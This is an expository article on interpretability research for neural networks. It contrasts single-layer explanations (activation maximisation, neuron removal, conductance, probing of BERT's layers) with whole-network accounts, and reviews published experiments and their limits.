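# Single-layer and whole-network explanations of deep neural networks

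## What a one-layer explanation of a neural network claims

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a prediction by passing lists of numbers through a series of many steps, called layers. In the basic design, a layer takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative results to zero. Training makes a very large number of small adjustments to the weights until the predictions are good. A neuron is a single number that a layer computes, and a layer's activations are the values of its neurons for a particular input.

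At the end, the network gives each possible answer a raw score called a logit. For an image classifier, the answers are categories such as "tabby cat". For a language model, they are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It therefore often makes more sense to track the difference between two competing answers' logits than either logit alone.

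Engineers choose a neural network's layers and training procedure, but not what its individual weights do. Interpretability research studies the trained network to try to find out. A large network has dozens of layers and billions of weights, so researchers have often started with one piece of it. They have searched for the image that most strongly activates one neuron, trained small classifiers (probes) to identify grammar from one layer's activations, and looked for the layer that stores a particular fact. Such work gives one-layer explanations. A whole-network explanation traces a prediction through all the layers that produced it.

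It is not obvious how to divide a network into pieces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore study features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in a layer's activations rather than as one neuron. Whole layers may also be the wrong unit. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into neurons or layers, and cite work suggesting that some representations span several layers.

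### The running sum

In the basic design a layer's output replaces its input. Most current networks do something else. A residual connection carries the layer's input past the layer, and the network adds the layer's output to it:

h_l = h_(l-1) + F_l(h_(l-1))

Here h_l is the state after layer l, and F_l(h_(l-1)) is the update that layer l alone adds. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes connections of this form as the backbone of modern large language models. Those models are transformers, in which each layer (or block) has two parts, both included in F_l. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

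Substituting the formula into itself, layer after layer, gives the final state of a network with L layers:

h_L = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2(h_1) + ... + F_L(h_(L-1))

The starting term h_0 is the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the input token. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds to it.

A transformer computes the logit of an answer by multiplying the final state by a fixed list of weights for that answer, called its unembedding vector. Multiplication distributes over addition, so the logit is also a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this sum down to single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention part. The terms are not independent. For example, F_12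 takes h_11 as its input, and h_11 already contains eleven earlier updates.

Some recent designs no longer keep one plain sum. Hyper-Connections carry several parallel streams and learn how strongly each layer reads from and writes to each of them. According to Li and colleagues, several recent large models use a simplified version, in which each stream changes only by what the layers write to it. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a further departure, Attention Residuals, in which the network forms its state at each point as a learned weighted combination of earlier outputs. An update can therefore have a large weight at one layer and a small weight at the next.

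### Present, used, produced

Suppose a researcher reports that layer 12 of a language model "handles" grammar. This could mean that grammatical information is present in the activations after layer 12 and can be recovered from them. It could also mean that the network uses the information there, so changing it would change the output, or that layer 12 produced the information.

It is easiest to show that information is present at a layer, but this doesn't show that the layer produced it or that later layers use it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so what layer 3 writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. A probe at layer 12 will detect that information whether or not any layer above 12 depends on it.

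In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) measured separately whether information is present at a layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model, and whether the model uses it there. They generated 28 conversations about planning a research project, between speakers at four levels of expertise from high-school student to professor. No speaker stated a credential, so the model had to infer its partner's level from how the partner wrote. Probes predicted that level best after layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The researchers then took two conversations that differed only in one participant's expertise, added the difference between their activations to one of the runs, and measured how much the change carried through to the last layer. On a scale where 1 means complete transfer, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. It exceeded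 0.90 from layer 40 on, although the probes' accuracy had fallen to near chance by then.

So the layer where the partner's expertise was easiest to read was a poor place to change it, and vice versa. This result comes from one model and a small set of conversations that the same model wrote, and the layer numbers will surely differ elsewhere, but the general point has wider support. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the features that probes rely on act mainly as readouts and do not drive behaviour, though a smaller set influences both the probe and the model. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then test. A failed intervention is not decisive either, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same behaviour by another path.

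It is hard to say exactly what a layer produces, because it computes its output from the states below it and so cannot create information about the input that those states lacked. It can fetch information from another position in the text, or rearrange what is already there into a form that later layers can use. A claim that layer 12 produced something needs at least a comparison with the state after layer 11, and even a sharp improvement between the two may only mean that layer 12 made existing information easier to read.

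### Three measures of a layer's part

Several numbers can express how much a layer matters to a prediction. Three of them recur throughout the cases that follow.

A layer's direct contribution is its term in the sum that makes up the logit. This term is the dot product of the layer's update and the answer's unembedding vector. For the logit gap between answers a and b, the difference between their unembedding vectors replaces the single vector. The direct contribution excludes any effect the layer has through later layers.

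The removal effect is the change in the output when a researcher switches the layer off and recomputes everything after it. One way to switch a layer off is to replace its update with zeros. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) instead substitutes the update that the same layer computed for other prompts, which keeps the numbers in a range that the later layers normally receive. The paper calls the removal effect the total effect and the other quantity the direct effect, terms from the statistics of causation.

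The learning share concerns training. A network starts with random weights, and each small training step changes the weights of every layer a little. To a close approximation, the resulting change in the output is a sum over layers:

change in output ≈ sum over l of (sensitivity of the output to layer l's weights) × (change in layer l's weights)

Layer l's learning share is the sum of its terms over all of training. *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis* (Dandi and Jacot, 2021) uses this kind of split to define each layer's contribution to the fall in training error.

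The three can disagree because they make different comparisons. The direct contribution leaves out everything that later layers do with an update, while the removal effect includes it. A component that mainly produces input for later components can therefore have a small direct contribution and a large removal effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found such a component in the language model Chinchilla as it answered multiple-choice questions. This attention head, in layer 24, had a large total effect, most of which ran through other heads that picked out the correct letter. The two measures are nearly equal at the last layer because no later layers use its update.

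Of the three measures, only the learning share compares the trained network with its initial state. If a layer were frozen at its random initial weights, its learning share would be zero. Its direct contribution and removal effect could still be large, because the rest of the network would have learned to use its output.

Despite its name, layer-wise relevance propagation is a whole-network method. It passes credit for a prediction back through all the layers and keeps the total constant from one layer to the next.

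### Twenty-four blocks

Suppose a network of 24 blocks chooses between two answers. Each block adds 0.25 to the logit gap in favour of the right one, and the embedding adds nothing, so the final gap is 24 × 0.25 = 6.0. Softmax turns that into odds of about 403 to 1.

After block 12, the running gap is 3.0 in favour of the right answer, and a probe at that point may read the answer correctly on every input. Yet block 12 supplied only 0.25 of the final gap of 6.0, about 4%, and a probe after block 11, where the gap is 2.75, could do just as well. If someone removes block 12 and the later blocks do not react, the gap falls to 5.75 and the odds to about 314 to 1, which leaves the probability of the right answer above 99.6%. The perfect probe and the nearly harmless removal are both correct findings about block 12, but neither determines its learning share, because the example does not specify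 how the 24 blocks acquired their weights.

Real networks depart from this arithmetic in two ways. The first is normalisation. Transformers rescale the state to a standard size before passing it to each part of a block, and again before computing the logits. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 24 updates are the same list of numbers and the embedding is too small to matter. Removing block 12 shrinks the final state by 1/24, but the normalisation then divides by a number that is smaller by the same proportion, so the gap stays at 6.0. The later blocks also receive a rescaled state, so their updates don't change. Block 12 therefore has a removal effect of zero, even though its direct contribution is still 0.25.

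Researchers usually get round the problem by holding the scale fixed at the value it had in the original run. That makes the sum exact again, but it can misstate what would happen without the component. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the fixed-scale figure for each attention head of the language model GPT-2 Small with the exact figure, found by subtracting the head's output from the final state and normalising again. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation, and the difference dropped to zero. Because they measured heads, the 49% does not carry over to a block's share, but it is reason enough to treat a figure like "4% of the gap" as approximate.

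The second departure is that later blocks respond to earlier ones. If blocks 13 to 24 could contribute nothing without block 12's output, removing block 12 would eliminate both its own contribution of 0.25 and their 3.0, and the gap would fall to 2.75. In a model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution would alone, although one would expect it to do at least as much. This was in part because later layers made up for some of the loss. The effect of removing block 12 may therefore be larger or smaller than 0.25, and a researcher cannot tell which from the direct contribution alone.

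### What one full layer does settle

A mathematical fact supports the one-layer view. In a plain feedforward network, where each layer receives input only from the layer directly below, the full state of any one layer determines the output. Earlier layers can affect the output only through that state. The same is true of residual networks if "state" means the running sum and not the update alone. *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks* (2025) derives this property from the residual formula, in which h_l completely determines h_(l+1).

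Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the states after any one layer of a transformer determine the probabilities of the next token, however those states came about. They also tested this in six language models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. When they copied states from one run into a run on a different task, the output probabilities exactly matched those of the first run at every layer. Transformers with Attention Residuals are an exception, because their later layers can draw directly on the outputs of earlier layers, so no single layer's output is enough to determine the probabilities.

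The proof covers the states at all token positions together. It doesn't extend to a single neuron, a single feature or the state at one position. This probably explains how the difference injected at layer 8 in Llama could have almost no effect. Okamoto and Sarti took their activations at one position, just before the model's next turn. If they had replaced the layer-8 states at every position, the new states would have determined the output. Presumably the later layers used evidence about the partner from elsewhere in the conversation.

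The guarantee also holds equally for every layer, including layer 0, the bare embeddings. The input text also determines the output, but nobody would call it an explanation of the output. Sufficiency therefore cannot identify layer 12 as the place where the answer arises. It also doesn't show how the state formed, since twelve small steps and one large one could produce identical numbers, or how later layers use the state. Two networks with the same state after layer 12 but different weights in later layers can give different answers to the same question.

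## Image networks: pictures of what one neuron responds to

Researchers did much of their early work on image networks one neuron at a time, even though a single neuron's activation, unlike the full state of its layer, does not determine the output. They were helped by a simple way to draw what a neuron responds to. Most of these networks are convolutional, meaning a layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. This produces a grid of activations called a channel. Researchers usually treat a whole channel as one "unit" and average its activations over the grid.

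### Climbing the gradient

Activation maximisation starts with a trained network whose weights stay fixed. The researcher picks a unit and feeds in an image of random noise. The researcher then computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that raises the activation fastest, and changes the image slightly in that direction. After many repetitions of these two steps, the activation stops rising, and the resulting image is the unit's picture.

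Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and wrote it as an optimisation problem:

x* = arg max h_ij(θ, x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here θ stands for the network's weights, h_ij is the activation of unit i in layer j, and ρ fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without that constraint, the search could often raise the activation just by making the pixels larger. For a unit in the first layer, which adds up weighted pixels, the solution is the unit's own weights, rescaled. Units in higher layers have no such formula, and the search may stop at a local maximum.

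Erhan and colleagues tried the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They started from nine different noise images. To their surprise, most of them led to roughly the same picture, and a unit's picture mostly activated that unit and not its neighbours. They concluded that single units were interpretable.

Large networks trained on photographs were harder to visualise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization* that an unrestricted search produces an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Much of the work since 2009 had therefore gone into regularisation, or constraints that push the search towards natural-looking images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) visualised convolutional classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.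 Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) combined several new regularisers to get clearer pictures in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*.

Olah and colleagues sort the regularisers into three families. The first penalises fine detail, for example by blurring the image at each step, which also removes genuine edges. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The third uses a separate model, trained on real images, to keep the search among realistic ones. This gives the most lifelike pictures but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the separate model.

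The picture also depends on what the researcher maximises, which can be one neuron, a channel, a whole layer or the score of a class. For classes, Olah and colleagues got better pictures from logits than from probabilities. Their usual explanation is that the search can raise a softmax probability by lowering the scores of competing classes, without adding anything that looks like the chosen one, though they are not sure this is the whole reason.

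### Edges, textures, parts, objects

Olah and colleagues drew pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. Google Research's post *Feature Visualization* (2017), which has the same title as their paper, summarises the explanation that the pictures supported. The early layers detect edges, and later layers build textures from edges, patterns from textures, and parts of objects from patterns. In the highest layers, some pictures resemble whole objects.

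The pictures are better evidence for the order of features in this account than for the claim that the network "uses" them. They give evidence about what units in each layer respond to most strongly. They don't establish whether the network used those textures and parts to label a particular photograph of a cat, or how much any unit contributed.

A single picture can mislead even as a description of one unit. One unit's picture had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues used the search to produce several different pictures, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. It even responded to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

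### Tests with people

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit and two new photographs, and had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with natural photographs that strongly activated the unit. They also answered faster with the natural photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, and experts did no better than laypeople.

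So synthetic pictures are informative, but ordinary photographs are more so. Synthetic pictures have the practical advantage that researchers can make them without the network's training images, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) mention in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. Olah and colleagues also gave a reason to expect synthetic pictures to isolate what a unit responds to better than photographs do. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so photographs cannot easily show which of the two activates a unit, but a search that builds an image from scratch should include only what raises the activation.

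Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that reasoning in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two versions, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to choose the version that activated the unit more. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic pictures as references, and 66% to 67% with natural photographs or the other kinds of reference. With no references they were still right 60% of the time, presumably because they could guess that covering the main object would reduce the activation more. Synthetic pictures did not have the expected advantage in helping participants separate causes from coincidences.

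*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine vision models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, in a task like Borowski's. Participants scored about 80% with natural photographs for all the models, and slightly worse on the newest designs. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, even though a larger network has more units, so each could specialise. Participants did better with natural photographs than with synthetic pictures in every model where the researchers tested both.

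The same study also tested two of the models on a harder version of the task. In the original version, the photograph to be identified was among the unit's strongest activators in the whole collection. The harder version used photographs from the 99th percentile, which still activated the unit more than almost all others, and scores fell sharply. With synthetic pictures, which the study tried on only one of the two models, scores fell close to 50%. This seems to mean that people had learned something about a unit's extreme responses but little about its ordinary ones, which account for most of its role in real predictions.

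### Pictures that part company with behaviour

People's scores depend on the people as well as the pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined the pictures without human judges. They first built a network for which the method produces misleading pictures. To GoogLeNet they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during the search, with 99.5% accuracy. They then added a unit that copies a "feather" unit when the input is a photograph and a "donut" unit when it is synthetic. The new unit's picture shows a donut, although the only photographs the unit responds to are of feathers. After they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

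Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that few people would build such a network, but it led them to ask whether ordinary networks also process the pictures differently from photographs. They made pictures for the answer units in the last layer of a normal GoogLeNet, because each of those units stands for a known category. They then fed the pictures back in and compared the activations in every layer with those produced by photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories.

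Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the pictures scored near 0, meaning that a "cat" picture resembled photographs of cats about as little as a photograph of a pizza would. Similarity rose only in the last third. The network processes the picture and the photograph in largely different ways before giving the same answer, so the picture is poor evidence of how the network processes photographs. This result covers only one network and one way of making pictures. Some mismatch in the lowest layers would be harmless, but the mismatch extends well into the middle layers, where the network represents parts of objects according to the edges-to-objects story.

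Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on the method itself. Suppose a researcher knows the images that give a unit's highest and lowest activation, and both values. Two units can share all four facts, yet one may stay near its maximum for almost every other image and the other near its minimum. A researcher who always guesses the midpoint will be wrong by at most half the unit's range. No rule based on those four facts can guarantee a smaller error, even if the researcher knows that a neural network computes the activation. This limit applies to the worst case. Units in trained networks may be more predictable, and the 82% in Borowski's experiment suggests that many are.

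### The same search on BERT

Text poses a further difficulty because a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but no word lies partway between "green" and "red". Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to solve this for BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. They let the search use weighted mixtures of words and gradually forced it to settle on single ones. The resulting sentences often activated the neuron no more strongly than the sentences the search had started from. In one run, "hands" activated the neuron most, but its weight had fallen almost to zero by the time the mixture was reduced to a single word.

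They had more success with a whole layer. They recorded all of a layer's activations for a sentence, searched for an input that would reproduce them, and recovered much of the sentence, particularly from the early layers. This is roughly what we would expect if a layer's full state retains far more information than any one neuron does.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the result be a word. For each of 924 BERT neurons, they searched for any input vector that maximised the activation, and compared it with the best single word in BERT's vocabulary. The best vectors reached an average activation of 42.5 and the best words 1.3, about 3% as much. The vectors were also not close to any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the nearest one. By comparison,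 "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67, and "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. Their 3% result is weaker evidence than it looks because they used no regulariser, and they acknowledge that their vectors may be the textual equivalent of the noise images that an unrestricted search finds in vision. Their experiment with groups of neurons avoids part of this problem. For each of 100 words, they took the neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum, and searched for an input that activated the whole group. The nearest word to that input was never the original one with groups of 10 neurons, but it was the original in 67% of cases with groups of 250. This is partly circular, as they concede, because they chose the neurons by their response to the word, but the difference still suggests that the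 information is spread over many neurons.

Searching over real text has since become more practical. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) adapts a technique for attacking language models to search for fluent prompts that activate a chosen neuron. The failures on BERT were therefore partly due to the search method.

### Removing single units

Even a perfect picture would leave open whether the network needs the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured removal effects for single units in three image networks of 2, 11 and 50 layers. They set one unit's activation to zero and recorded how much the network's error on test images grew. They compared this with the unit's class selectivity:

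selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. Pictures of units like this look the most convincing, so one might expect removing these units to do the most damage.

Removing more selective units did not generally do more damage. In the smallest network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the 11-layer network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of a pattern in the early layers. In the 50-layer network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels depended more on individual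 units than networks that had learned real categories.

They warned that looking for the ideal input of a single unit may mislead. But they measured selectivity for categories such as "cat", not features such as fur or curves, and they say the result may not carry over to features. A fur detector would score low on their index because many animals have fur, but it could still matter a great deal. They also averaged the damage over all test images, which can hide a unit that is decisive for a few of them.

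### Dividing one prediction among a layer's neurons

Neuron conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, assigns credit for one prediction at a time. It compares the actual image x with an uninformative baseline x′, such as a black image, and follows the output F as the image brightens from one to the other. The images along the way are x′ + α(x − x′), with α rising from 0 to 1. The conductance of a neuron y is

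Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫ (∂F/∂y) (∂y/∂x_i) dα

where the sum runs over the pixels i and the integral over α from 0 to 1. Summed over the pixels, (x_i − x′_i) times ∂y/∂x_i is just the rate at which y changes as the image brightens, so the formula is simpler than it looks:

Cond(y) = ∫ (∂F/∂y) (dy/dα) dα

The method multiplies how fast the neuron's activation is changing by how sensitive the output is to the neuron, and adds up these products along the path. It uses the whole path because an output can depend on a neuron but no longer respond to small changes in it at the final image, once the neuron has had its full effect.

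Now take all the neurons y_1, y_2, ... of one layer, and suppose that the image can influence the output only through them. By the chain rule, the rate of change of the output is the sum of their terms:

dF/dα = Σ_j (∂F/∂y_j) (dy_j/dα)

Integrating both sides gives F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the conductances on the right. The conductances of the layer's neurons therefore add up to the entire change in the prediction.

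Unlike conductances, removal effects do not have to add up to the change in output. Suppose the output is the product of two neurons, y_1 × y_2, and both rise steadily from 0 to 1. Each neuron has a conductance of 0.5, and the two conductances sum to the full change of 1. But removing either neuron reduces the output to 0, so each has a removal effect of 1, and the two effects sum to 2.

The sum is also the same for every layer, so it cannot show that one layer matters more than another. Credit that goes to fur detectors in one layer goes again, in full, to units in later layers. In a residual network, the rule applies to the running sum after a layer, not to the layer's update alone, because the residual connection carries information past the update.

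How much of the change a single neuron accounts for is a separate, empirical question. In a layer of 256 units, the average share is about 0.4%, but the shares can be very uneven. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied 5,484 filters in GoogLeNet and found that, for a given image, a few of them received much of the credit. Across 100 images, removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the predicted label, and only three images needed more than ten removals. Changing a label is an easier test than accounting for the whole prediction, since the score only has to fall below the runner-up's. Even so, this is good evidence that some image predictions depend heavily on a few units.

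The same researchers also tested a text classifier that judges whether reviews are positive or negative. By contrast, a relatively large number of its 256 filters influenced every prediction.

The GoogLeNet result is compatible with the removal experiments. Some of the network's influential filters had high conductance for images with quite different labels. One filter highlighted glare and another highlighted red regions, neither of which is specific to one category.

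### Reading the weights between pictures

The best defence of the pictures is that researchers can combine them with the network's weights. Circuits, a series of articles that Olah, Cammarata and others began in 2020, treated the pictures as provisional labels for GoogLeNet's units. Once the units in neighbouring layers have labels, the weights between them are easier to interpret. For example, a large positive weight from a "wheel" unit to a "car" unit suggests that the network uses wheels to detect cars, which would be hard to infer from the weight if the units were unlabelled.

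Curve detectors were the researchers' most thorough example. The pictures suggested that certain units respond to curves at particular angles, and the researchers checked this with photographs and with artificial curves that they rotated step by step. They then examined the weights connecting line detectors in earlier layers to these units. The weights were positive where a line would run along the curve the unit responds to and negative where it would cut across it. This explains how one layer builds its curve detectors from the layers below. It also tested the label suggested by the pictures, since the weights could have not matched it.

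This answers part of the criticism, since the argument no longer depends on the picture being right. It works less well for units like the one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, because no single label explains their weights. It is also slow, as GoogLeNet alone has about 7,000 units. And we cannot tell from the weights into a curve detector how much that detector contributed to the label of a particular photograph. That requires a measure such as conductance or removal.

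Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures alongside natural examples, to form hypotheses and not to confirm them. They also propose their layer-by-layer comparison as a check for any new method of making the pictures. More recent reviews, by Sharkey and colleagues in 2025 and Barez and colleagues in 2026, question whether the neuron is the right unit to explain. Activation maximisation also works for other units. Thompson and colleagues applied it to arbitrary directions in a language model's activations, and it could produce examples for the features that researchers now learn with trained dictionaries.

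## BERT: reading grammar and meaning off each layer

Activation maximisation is hard to apply to words because they are discrete, but another one-layer method, the probe, suits them. Linguists have labelled large collections of sentences by hand for grammar and meaning, so researchers can probe each layer of a language model for those labels. Much of this work has been on BERT.

BERT is a transformer that processes all the words of a sentence together. Its developers trained it on 3.3 billion words of English without grammatical labels, mainly by hiding some of the words and making the network predict them from the words on both sides. The base version has 12 layers and the large version has 24.

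To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through BERT, records the state at each word's position after a chosen layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from that state. The researcher keeps BERT's weights frozen because training them could change BERT's states to suit the task, and the probe would then no longer measure what BERT had learned from predicting words. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences left out of training.

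### Eight tasks from the old pipeline

Before neural networks, natural language processing (NLP) software often worked in stages. It tagged each word's part of speech, parsed the grammar, found the names, worked out who did what to whom, and then linked pronouns to what they stood for. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

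They used eight labelling tasks. Three concern grammar: the part of speech of a word, the type of a phrase (its constituent label), and the dependency between two words, such as "me" being the object of "help". Entity labelling sorts names into types such as people, organisations and places. Semantic role labelling identifies a phrase's role in an event, such as who acted or who was acted upon. Coreference labelling tests whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The last two tasks cover finer properties of an event's participants (semantic proto-roles) and relations between two nouns, such as an object and its destination.

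The probe receives only BERT's states at the words it must label, not the rest of the sentence. Classifying whether "you" and "Tony" refer to the same person therefore depends on the context BERT has already encoded in those states.

### Two ways to give a task a layer

Tenney and colleagues' first measure lets one probe use every layer at once. The probe's input is a weighted sum of the states at a word's position:

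h_mix = γ × (s_0 h_0 + s_1 h_1 + ... + s_L h_L)

The weights s_0 to s_L are positive and add up to 1, and γ sets the overall scale. Training fits them together with the probe, separately for each task. This technique is called scalar mixing. The centre of gravity then summarises the weights as an average layer number:

centre of gravity = sum over l of l × s_l

The weighted sum draws on all the layers, so a high weight on layer 15 does not mean that the probe would work with layer 15 alone. The weights also apply to each layer's state, not to the update that the layer adds. Because BERT has residual connections, an early layer's update is part of every later state, and equal weights on the states therefore put most of the weight on the early layers' updates. For example, if all 25 weights for BERT-large (24 layers plus the embeddings) are equal and we ignore BERT's rescaling, the update from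 layer 1 has a total weight of 24/25 in the sum, while the update from layer 24 has only 1/25.

The second measure uses a series of probes. The first receives only the embeddings, the next receives a weighted sum of the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up to the full network. The gain from layer l is the improvement in the probe's score when layer l becomes available:

Δ_l = Score(P_l) − Score(P_(l−1))

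The score is F1, which combines how many of the true labels a probe finds with how many of its answers are right. The expected layer averages the layer numbers, weighted by the gains:

expected layer = (sum over l of l × Δ_l) / (sum over l of Δ_l), with l running from 1 to L

This average leaves out whatever the probe can already do with the embeddings. Tenney and colleagues found that the probe tagged 89% of words correctly at layer 0, so the expected layer for parts of speech describes only the minority of words whose tag depends on context.

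In BERT-large, the tasks appeared across the layers in roughly the same order as in the traditional NLP pipeline: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. The 12-layer version showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth.

The two measures differed on where in the network this happened. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can classify from shallow cues. They also observed that the highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layer that improved the score. This makes sense because each layer adds to a running sum, so the state at that depth contains what all the useful layers have added.

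Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through the 12-layer version. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. By layer 2 or 3 they had identified it as the thing being "smoked", and over layers 3 to 7, according to the researchers' poster, the entity label changed from place to organisation (the sports team). The probes therefore identified the word's semantic role before settling on its entity type, which reverses the pipeline order. Tenney and colleagues infer that BERT used the role to revise the entity type. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not alter the role to test whether the entity label would change too.

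### When the average hides the spread

Very different profiles can have the same average layer. The centre of gravity is 12 if all the mixing weight falls on layer 12 of BERT-large, and also if the weight is spread equally across layers 0 to 24. The expected layer has the same problem. A task that gains 10 points at layer 5 has an expected layer of 5, and so does a task that gains 8 points at layer 1 and 2 points at layer 21.

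Tenney and colleagues reported that the mixing weights for proto-roles and noun relations were close to uniform, and that probes solved the harder examples gradually across nearly all the layers. The average layer therefore does not locate these tasks in a particular part of the network.

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested the ordering statistically. A task's expected layer correlated very strongly with its position in the pipeline (r = 0.933), but its centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319, which could easily be chance with eight tasks). Tasks later in the pipeline also had gains spread more evenly over the layers (r = −0.869 between pipeline position and a measure of unevenness).

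That second correlation offers another explanation for the first. A task's expected layer is low if its gains all come early, and 12.5 if they are spread evenly over 24 layers. The tasks could therefore line up in pipeline order even if BERT handles none of them late. The gains for all eight tasks peaked within the first four layers, and for six of them in the first layer. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit equally well with grammar and meaning developing in parallel throughout the network, with meaning spread more evenly.

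They then built a probe that chooses its layer weights separately for each sentence, and trained it on ten other tasks with 20 random seeds. The probe favoured low layers for simple surface properties, such as sentence length. Among the grammatical and semantic tasks, the best layer had almost no relation to the task's supposed level (a rank correlation of 0.134). The favoured layer also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of more than one layer, out of 12, for six of the ten tasks. The word positions that the probe relied on varied much less. At almost every layer, it used the verb to identify tense and the subject noun to identify the subject's number.

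The results also depend on the choice of test sentences. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original results on BERT-base but disputed their interpretation. They examined context length, the distance between the first and last word that a label involves. For several tasks, including coreference and dependencies, the expected layer rose as longer examples were added. Coreference may therefore appear to be processed in later layers partly because its examples span more words.

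Differences in example length can reverse the order of two tasks. Within every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities, but they come out higher if all the dependency examples span nine or more words and all the entity examples span three to five. By varying the mix of lengths for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven tasks. The profile is not arbitrary, since most orders could not be produced this way and some pairs of tasks kept their order whatever the mix. But a ranking from one dataset with no control for length cannot establish that the type of task, grammatical or semantic, determines the layer.

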